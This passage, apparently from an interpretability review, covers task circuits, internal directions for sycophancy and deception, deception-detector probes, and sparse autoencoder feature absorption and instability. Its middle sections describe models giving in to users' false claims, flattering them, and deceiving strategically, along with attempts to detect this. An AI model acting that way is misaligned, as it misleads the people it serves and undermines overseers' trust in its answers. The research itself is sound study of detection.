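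The scoring method can also make tasks look more separate than they are. Like activation patching, it misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, so every circuit would leave out general-purpose components for reading sums. Han and colleagues repeated the removals in one model, replacing activations with zeros instead of values from the altered prompts. The damage within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, though it was still much larger than the damage to other domains. But they zeroed the same neurons as before, so this check can't reveal components that the scoring missed.

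### Tasks on the border

If the division between language and arithmetic comes from choosing clear examples, it should be hardest to maintain on tasks that mix the two. Kisako and colleagues wrote several such tasks and compared circuits in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each task's circuit consisted of the top 2.5 percent of connections between components.

| Task | Example | Answer | Most similar circuits |
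|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 | Sum in words |
| Sum in words | two times one plus three | five | Sum in digits |
| Write an expression in words | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three | The reverse conversion |
| Find the first step | 6 + 2 * 5 | 2 * 5 | No consistent group |
| Match a verb to its subject | The keys on the cabinet | are | Other language tasks |

The model's circuits depended more on the task than on the symbols in the input. They were similar for sums in digits and sums in words, but different for calculating an expression and writing the same expression out in words. Circuits for language and arithmetic also worked poorly on each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic are generally dissociated.

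Some tasks did not separate as clearly. Finding the first step of a calculation seems to be part of arithmetic, but its circuit did not consistently belong to either side. Circuits for school word problems fell between those for sums and those for conversion, although the models answered at most 37 percent of these problems correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for writing expressions in words could also calculate them reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the fixed limit of 2.5 percent let in connections that the conversion didn't need.

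They also tested whether models analyse the structure of sentences and expressions in the same way. In one task, the model had to give the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In the task of finding the first step, it had to give the innermost part of an expression. The circuit for each task didn't work on the other, possibly because the models don't break an expression into steps at all and instead use something like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

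The boundaries also varied between models. When the researchers divided each model's circuits into two clusters, agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.63 on the adjusted Rand index but was as low as 0.29. Circuits that shared few connections sometimes worked on each other's tasks, perhaps because a few heavily used connections serve several tasks. Kisako and colleagues therefore warn that low overlap does not necessarily mean two mechanisms are independent.

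### Specialised work in shared parts

It is also unsafe to infer a lack of specialisation from high overlap. A person uses the same eyes to read a sentence and a written sum, and losing them would stop both tasks, but that doesn't make grammar and arithmetic one ability. Li and Subramani found what may be a similar case in Llama-3.2-3B. All six of their task circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads directed between a third and a half of its attention to the digits in sums, the truth values in logic problems and the names in indirect object prompts. It seems to retrieve the information each task is about, and later neurons could then treat each kind differently. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse might help models generalise.

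A single head can also send different information on different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads whose output, when translated into words, names the task. They compared prompts that state a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 percent of these heads were common to both styles. Earlier studies of another kind of task-related head found mostly different heads for the two styles, so the overlap depends on which kind of head researchers look for.

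One of the heads produced words like "cities" for both prompts about Japan. For a prompt about which company makes a product, the same head produced "companies". Yang and colleagues then copied the heads' average outputs into a prompt that said only "Japan:". Outputs from either style of prompt made the model name the capital more often, by similar amounts. Outputs from the related task of naming a country's currency did not have the same effect, even though related tasks use many of the same heads.

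A list of shared heads would not have shown this difference, so overlap between components doesn't rule out specialisation. The overlap still matters to anyone who wants to change one ability without affecting the others. Li and Subramani point out that some editing methods modify whole weight matrices, so an edit aimed at one fact could affect every task that depends on the same matrix. They think this concern applies less to methods that change particular directions in the activations.

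## Sycophancy and deception as names for several behaviours

Researchers can test skills such as language and arithmetic with tasks that have right answers, but sycophancy and deception are everyday words for judging people's conduct, and nobody designed them to pick out a computation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on five online dictionaries because its researchers found so little conceptual work on sycophancy. Studies of what happens inside models often use narrower definitions. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) concentrates on cases where a model gives a correct answer and changes it after the user disagrees.

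Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether the word covers one thing inside a model or several. They compared three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer.
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a user's true claim.
- Sycophantic praise: the model flatters the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the answer is right.

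If a model agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5, it may be showing sycophantic agreement, or it may just be bad at subtraction. To separate the two, Vennemeyer and colleagues first asked each question neutrally and kept it only if the model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time and clearly preferred the right answer to any alternative. They used one arithmetic dataset and eight datasets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In each dataset, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether praise was present.

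### Directions as differences between averages

To find a direction for a behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the model on examples with and without it and saved the residual stream at the end of each response. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

w = average(with the behaviour) − average(without it)

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers. The first is 1 if the response agrees with the user, and the second is 1 if the response is true.

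| Response | Activation |
|---|---|
| Agrees, true (genuine agreement) | (1, 1) |
| Agrees, false (sycophantic agreement) | (1, 0) |
| Disagrees, true | (0, 1) |
| Disagrees, false | (0, 0) |

If all four responses are equally common, the average without sycophantic agreement is (1/3, 2/3). The direction for sycophantic agreement is therefore (1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (2/3, 2/3).

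Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The two directions in the example are perpendicular. In Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but 0.07 by layer 25, and they moved somewhat closer after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

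### Changing one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what a model writes. They steered the models by adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, and measured all three behaviours. Without steering, the models nearly always agreed with true claims and rejected false ones, so the researchers tried to increase sycophantic agreement and praise and to reduce genuine agreement. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged across layers.

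| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
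| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The effects were smaller on harder material. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in about half of its answers to questions about popular misconceptions. Much stronger steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement could raise this rate by 2.9 points or lower it by 4.5, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points. In longer conversations where the user kept pressing, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position.

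The evidence on praise is narrower. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective and scoring how positive the adjective was. Their follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which this test doesn't measure.

### Whether separate directions mean separate mechanisms

The two-number layer has one number for agreement, one for truth and no separate part for sycophancy, yet its directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are perpendicular. If an early layer held only the number for agreement, both directions would be (2/3, 0), with a cosine of 1. The drop in cosine from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore mean merely that the model begins to represent whether the response is true.

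The same two numbers could explain the steering results. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement would push the model both to agree and to say something false. Both pushes favour repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement may hardly change. Vennemeyer and colleagues would still be right that no single direction controls sycophancy, but the separate directions would represent agreement and truth rather than two kinds of agreement.

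Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for the other two behaviours and found that steering still worked. In the two-number layer this would change nothing, because the directions are already perpendicular. A better control would measure one direction for agreement on matters of taste and another for the truth of statements with no user present, then remove both. If the direction for sycophantic agreement still worked, it would contain something more than agreement and truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

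Directions can also differ because the examples differ in topic or wording. In Llama-3.3-70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions computed from arithmetic with directions computed from general claims, and the cosine similarity was at most 0.68. To rule out an effect of topic or wording, researchers need examples that keep both the same with and without each behaviour. They should also split the examples of one behaviour by topic and compare the resulting directions. Two behaviours look distinct only if their directions differ more than the directions for different topics within one behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same questions for all three behaviours, so topic is unlikely to explain their main result.

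*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B whether it agreed that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, the model usually agreed with both sides. Its activations in these cases occupied a different region from its activations when it agreed with facts, such as that the Earth is round. The overlap between the two regions was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when the same activations were split at random. However, a random split mixes topics such as pets and planets across both halves, while the real comparison separates them, so topic alone could produce the difference.

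Buchan's steering experiment, by contrast, reduced both kinds of agreement with a single direction, computed as average disagreement minus average agreement. Agreement with both sides of a question fell by 89 percent and agreement with correct facts by 14 percent, from similar starting levels. A test that used only false claims would have missed the drop in agreement with correct facts.

### Results that depend on the model

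Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) divided sycophantic agreement further, into factual and opinion cases, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual cases, a model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user pushes back. In the opinion cases, it starts neutral and then adopts the user's view. They computed a direction for each type and trained probes to recognise sycophantic responses. A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random sycophantic response above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

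| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts look nearly the same in Gemma but different in Llama. Steering results were consistent with this. In Llama, steering with the direction for opinion cases changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the direction for factual cases changed it by only 19.

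Baez and colleagues matched the datasets for topic, length, number of turns and the wording of the pushback. Both models started from the same prompts, so a difference between the two sets of prompts can't easily explain why only Llama separated them. But each model wrote its own replies, and Baez and colleagues expect some irrelevant differences to remain.

Steering also gives limited evidence about mechanisms, because a direction can produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding directions for particular kinds of sycophancy to neutral activations reproduced most of the behaviour, with scores of 0.98 for one kind and 0.86 for another. Removing the same directions when the model was being sycophantic changed its behaviour by less than 7 percent. Different directions can also have similar effects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in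 Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which directions for doubt and scrutiny achieved 68 to 98 percent of the reduction in sycophancy that a direction made for sycophancy did, although they were largely unrelated to it geometrically.

### Evidence for a common cause

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts where the user was wrong and prompts where the user was right, and separately by how much it differed between true and false statements with no user involved. The two rankings shared between 40 and 87 percent of their top heads, with a median of 67 percent. In two models, Pandey also used path patching to measure the effects of individual connections, and these effects correlated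 at above 0.97 between the two tasks.

Both comparisons vary whether a claim is true, so they will find heads that respond to false claims regardless of what the model does next. Pandey's control supports this. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were shared when the second task involved judging correctness, but only 5 when it didn't. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophantic agreement fell from 39 to 3.5 percent, while the share of common heads fell only from 79 to 71 percent. The shared heads probably help the model detect an error, and other parts of the model affect whether it agrees anyway. So the behaviours do have something in common, but it is narrower than a general tendency to mislead.

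Agreement on opinions and factual sycophancy used many of the same attention heads, but along nearly perpendicular directions. As with language and arithmetic, the two behaviours look more alike when researchers count shared heads than when they compare directions.

### What "is the model lying?" asks

Researchers who study deception have the more basic problem of deciding which examples count. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that nobody can yet show that a detector of it works, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. "Is the model lying?" involves at least four separate questions, and the answer to any of them can change the label.

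| Question | A case that makes the label uncertain |
|---|---|
| What does the model represent as true? | It gives a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training. |
| What does it output? | It misleads by leaving something out, without stating anything false. |
| Does the mismatch serve an aim? | Its developers trained it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. |
| Is it playing a role? | Its instructions describe a fictional character who has something to hide. |

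Research on animals raises the same question about aims. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may or may not be trying to influence what its owner believes. An experimenter can test this by changing what the owner seems to believe and watching whether the dog's behaviour changes. The test is easier to interpret because we know roughly what animals want. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same output.

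Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem of roles with MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One of its prompts casts the model as a guard at a secret facility who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but it also described the guard snapping to attention and keeping his voice steady. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although the model seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often named an AI researcher. They acknowledge that asking about a prompt's realism may make the model suspicious.

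Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps to predict its behaviour. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning. When they gave it MASK's characters instead, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They think the instruction about Qwen really changed its belief, in which case the false claim was honest. A researcher who had recorded the model's belief about its identity in another conversation would have labelled the claim a lie.

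Researchers could avoid some of these problems by looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever their purpose. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts.

### Probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on how researchers define deception in its training prompts. They gave Gemma 2 9B an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement, and trained probes to tell which instruction the model had received. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of statements explained 2.5 percent. The result was almost the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

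Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent. But the instructions also differed in wording, so the 70.6 percent does not directly measure how much the kinds differ. On ten test datasets, a standard probe had an average AUC of 0.69 and the best single alternative had 0.72. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.80, but that choice used the test results.

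They also created test data for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies, so they knew in advance which probe matched each kind. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases, but it was among the three best in only 8. The probes' scores fell into about four groups, and those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, for instance, were very similar. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

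The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction. When the model, acting as a spokesperson for Boeing, answered a question truthfully, the probe marked the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to a departure from the role. A probe trained on outright lies classified the answer correctly.

A probe that detects deception well may not identify what produces it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested how well probes transfer between models that deceive on instruction and models that deceive unprompted, and found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

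Deception need not have a common internal cause either. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program's frequent use of discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can recognise the pattern and plan for it, but the program may find each move by searching through possible games, with no part that represents discovered attacks. They think language models are unlikely to work exactly like this, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

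## First-letter features and the choice of units

Studies of sycophancy and deception start with a word and look for a matching direction. Sparse autoencoders instead produce a long list of unlabeled directions, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. Even a property as simple as a word's first letter has raised problems for the widespread hope that this list would settle how to divide a network into units.

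### Why neurons gave way to dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) recounts how early researchers hoped to use single neurons as their units but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem known as polysemanticity. If a neuron fires on both legal citations and Korean names, you can't tell from its activation alone which of them is in the text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few properties are present at a time, but each neuron contributes to many directions.

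A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and rebuilds it in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f lists how strongly each of the autoencoder's hidden units, called latents, fires. The encoder (first line) determines which latents fire. The decoder (second line) has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by how strongly its latent fires, then adds up the results and a constant. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than the activation has numbers.

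Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from hundreds of latents, and no single latent would need a clear meaning.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "short". The activation for "sand" is then (1, 0), and the one for "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) has one latent for each property. On "short", both latents fire with strength 1, the decoder returns (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the total loss is 2λ. If only the S latent fired, the reconstruction would be (1, 0), with an error of 1 and a total loss of 1 + λ. If λ is below 1, the loss is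 lower when both fire, and both labels are accurate.

### How "short" absorbs the letter S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for such latents in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts gave the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and asked for the first letter of another, such as "dog". For comparison, they trained a linear probe to recognise each letter from the model's activation at the word.

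Latent 6510 in a publicly available layer 3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S words that the latent catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. But latent 6510 did not fire on "short", although the probe found the S and the model could name the letter. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead.

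Chanin and colleagues then ran two experiments on "short".

1. They set latent 1085 to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other latent did.
2. They took the probe's S direction out of latent 1085 and then set the latent to zero. This time the removal had no significant effect.

So the latent for "short" was supplying the first-letter information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because a specific latent has absorbed part of a general latent's function.

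The two-number example shows why training rewards absorption. If the second direction changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the "short" latent also supplies the S, so the encoder can switch off the S latent whenever the word is "short".

| Word | Activation | Latents that fire, accurate dictionary | Penalty | Latents that fire, absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | (1, 0) | S | λ | S | λ |
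| short | (1, 1) | S and "short" | 2λ | "short" | λ |
| dog | (0, 0) | None | 0 | None | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but the absorbing one costs less. Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The average penalty from the two latents is

λ[p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀]

where p₁₁ is the probability that both properties are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. If 100 of every 1,000 words start with S and 10 of those are "short", complete absorption lowers the total penalty from 110λ to 100λ. The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, so nothing pulls the other way.

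The proof does not require every decoder direction to have length 1, as many autoencoders do. The direction (1, 1) has a length of about 1.41, so if it were scaled down to length 1, its latent would have to fire at 1.41 to rebuild "short". That still incurs a smaller penalty than firing two latents at 1 each, so the penalty still favors absorption. Some newer autoencoders, called TopK, have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. Absorption helps them too, because it frees one of the k places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues observed it in a small simulation of a TopK variant.

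In other simulations, the autoencoder recovered four properties perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when a specific property occurred only with a more general one, as "short" occurs only with an initial S. When the specific property occurred with the general one 95 percent of the time, the latent for the general property still fired when both were present, but more weakly.

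### How widespread absorption is

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues collected words whose first letter the probe identified correctly even though none of that letter's latents activated. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent pointed at least slightly towards the letter and affected the answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

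They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those where fewer latents fired at once, and it varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed letter or the main latent still fires weakly.

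Adjusting the sparsity did not solve the problem either, and no autoencoder matched the probe. When few latents could fire, the letter latents were usually right but missed many words. They caught more words when more latents could fire, but also fired on wrong ones.

More training data doesn't seem to help either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found no systematic fall in absorption. Autoencoders trained on less data often did better. This fits the proof, because absorption lowers the loss that training minimises, so more thorough training shouldn't be expected to undo it.

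Absorption is easy to overlook because researchers usually label a latent by reading texts on which it fires, and those texts can't show the words it misses. Someone who uses latent 6510 to find words that start with S, for example, could read such texts and not notice that it misses "short". Harmless splitting is easier to spot. One Gemma dictionary had separate latents for words that start with uppercase "L" and lowercase "l", and a researcher who wants a single detector can combine them. Chanin and colleagues worry that absorption could also affect latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a missed case could matter much more.

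Changing the latents had equally uneven effects. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the one for another letter, the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Whether a larger dictionary is more complete

Dictionaries that are too small could explain these failures. Leask and colleagues tested whether any size gives canonical units, their term for a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

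They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if it duplicated something already there. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary mostly lowered the error. The second-smallest dictionary had 657 of these among its 1,536 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smallest dictionary was incomplete.

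Besides filling gaps, the larger dictionaries contained some latents that each resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of which fire at a time, or with nine latents such as "blue square", one of which fires at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

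To check whether large dictionaries contain latents that combine several features, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the latent for rugby included sports and words starting with R. We would expect to find these letters if specific latents had absorbed first-letter features. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

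### The same data with a different seed

Even at a fixed size, the list changes from one training run to the next. A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed, then matched each latent in one with its best counterpart in the other. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder agreed on the match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42 percent of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M and 30 percent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

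Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents were hard to label, but one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well. Its closest match in a second autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer, often foreign words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the citation latent.

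Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported less alarming results from a larger study in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

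The stability of latents also depends on the autoencoder's design. The main experiment used TopK. With the older design, which uses the sparsity penalty, 81 percent of latents were stable and only 0.3 percent were unstable at a similar level of sparsity. But that autoencoder accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues also found that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible latents. For Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of their latents closely matched latents in that one. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29 percent.

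### Different axes for the same region

Unstable latents, those that disappear between runs, tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

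Latents without a match in another run can still capture real structure. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle. One run might describe the circle's plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two latents firing. But the closest latents from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none count as a match.

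Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern on a larger scale. The unstable latents from different runs filled nearly the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. In an artificial example with 100 known features, 20 lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but recovered these 20 poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this result doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

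Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result. As the data grows, autoencoders trained on all of it and on a random part of it end up with the same directions, but only if the best dictionary is unique and some other conditions hold. The circle has no unique best dictionary, so, as with the XOR networks, more data doesn't help in choosing between candidates that fit equally well.

### Clear labels from an untrained model

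A clear label doesn't show that training produced a feature. Researchers commonly label a latent by having a language model read texts on which it fires and write a description. The model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that the latents of autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also get plausible descriptions. This is presumably because even a random network's activations depend on which word is present, so a latent can track a word or fragment that the network never learned to use.

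Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the problem with a randomly initialised GPT-2, whose latents could also score highly. But its share of stable latents fell sharply, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group across a wide range of matching thresholds. Retraining the autoencoder with new seeds can therefore reveal a failure that someone reading the labels would miss.

### Whether features stay independent

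People who steer a model with latents assume that changing one property won't affect the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences in which they controlled voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 383,000 generated sentences.

The latents appeared to separate the four properties well, judging by when they fired. Most latents tracked at most one property, although each property was spread over many latents. Sparse probes kept improving until they could use at least ten latents. The latents were also worse at isolating two properties that often occurred together. For most methods, this decline began once the correlation between the properties in the training sentences exceeded 0.5.

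When used for steering, however, a single latent generally affected several properties, even when the training sentences had not linked them. The latents affected separate parts of the activation space, but this did not keep the properties separate. An autoencoder's dictionary describes the activations at one layer, not how later layers combine them. Finding a latent that detects the past tense therefore does not identify one that changes only the tense, and there may be no such latent.

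### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the hope for dictionaries rests on the strong feature hypothesis, an assumption that researchers have rarely stated outright. Good evidence shows that networks represent some properties as directions, and the hypothesis extends this to everything a network computes with. If each direction also has one meaning that people can understand, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely. Paulo and Belrose link this idea to the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking, for instance, that it will never lie.

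Critics doubt that the world divides into a fixed list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a separate feature for each breed, and an autoencoder with enough latents could give every training example its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them. Some latents might also have a role only within the computation, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. Nobody could identify such a latent from the texts on which it fires.

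They also doubt that a system must represent everything it knows or wants. The chess program from the previous section, for example, can find discovered attacks by search alone. If we explain a player's move by saying that she pictures the board, we still have to explain how she uses that picture to choose a move. The explanation eventually has to end with a process rather than another representation. Similarly, an animal can behave as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible without representing that aim. If a language model had a goal of this kind, a complete list of its features might not include it.

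These arguments show only that a network could work this way, and language models may be simpler. They count against a safety guarantee that depends on a complete list of features, but not against using a dictionary to find particular ones. A latent that reliably fired when a model lied would be valuable even if the dictionary missed many other features.

### What a dictionary can still do

Leask and colleagues accept that autoencoders can be useful without being canonical, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide activations, not a list of the features a model "truly" uses. When researchers already know which property they want, Mueller and colleagues recommend a supervised method, because their probes identified the four properties much better than the autoencoders did. The case for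 dictionaries is strongest when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples.

Better training can reduce some of the variation between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the latents most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and contained more stable latents. Training one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity also reduced the share of unstable latents from 10 percent to 3 percent, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

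However, greater stability doesn't necessarily mean less absorption. If the "short" latent absorbs the S in every run, it will count as perfectly stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, autoencoders with the sparsity penalty had the most stable latents, and the same penalty rewards absorption in the proof. Chanin and colleagues thought the most promising remedies for absorption were extensions of the method that broke down the Einstein latent. That method trains a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. They also suggested sparsity penalties that treat latents as groups or as a hierarchy.

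## Explaining Claude 3.5 Haiku through a substitute model

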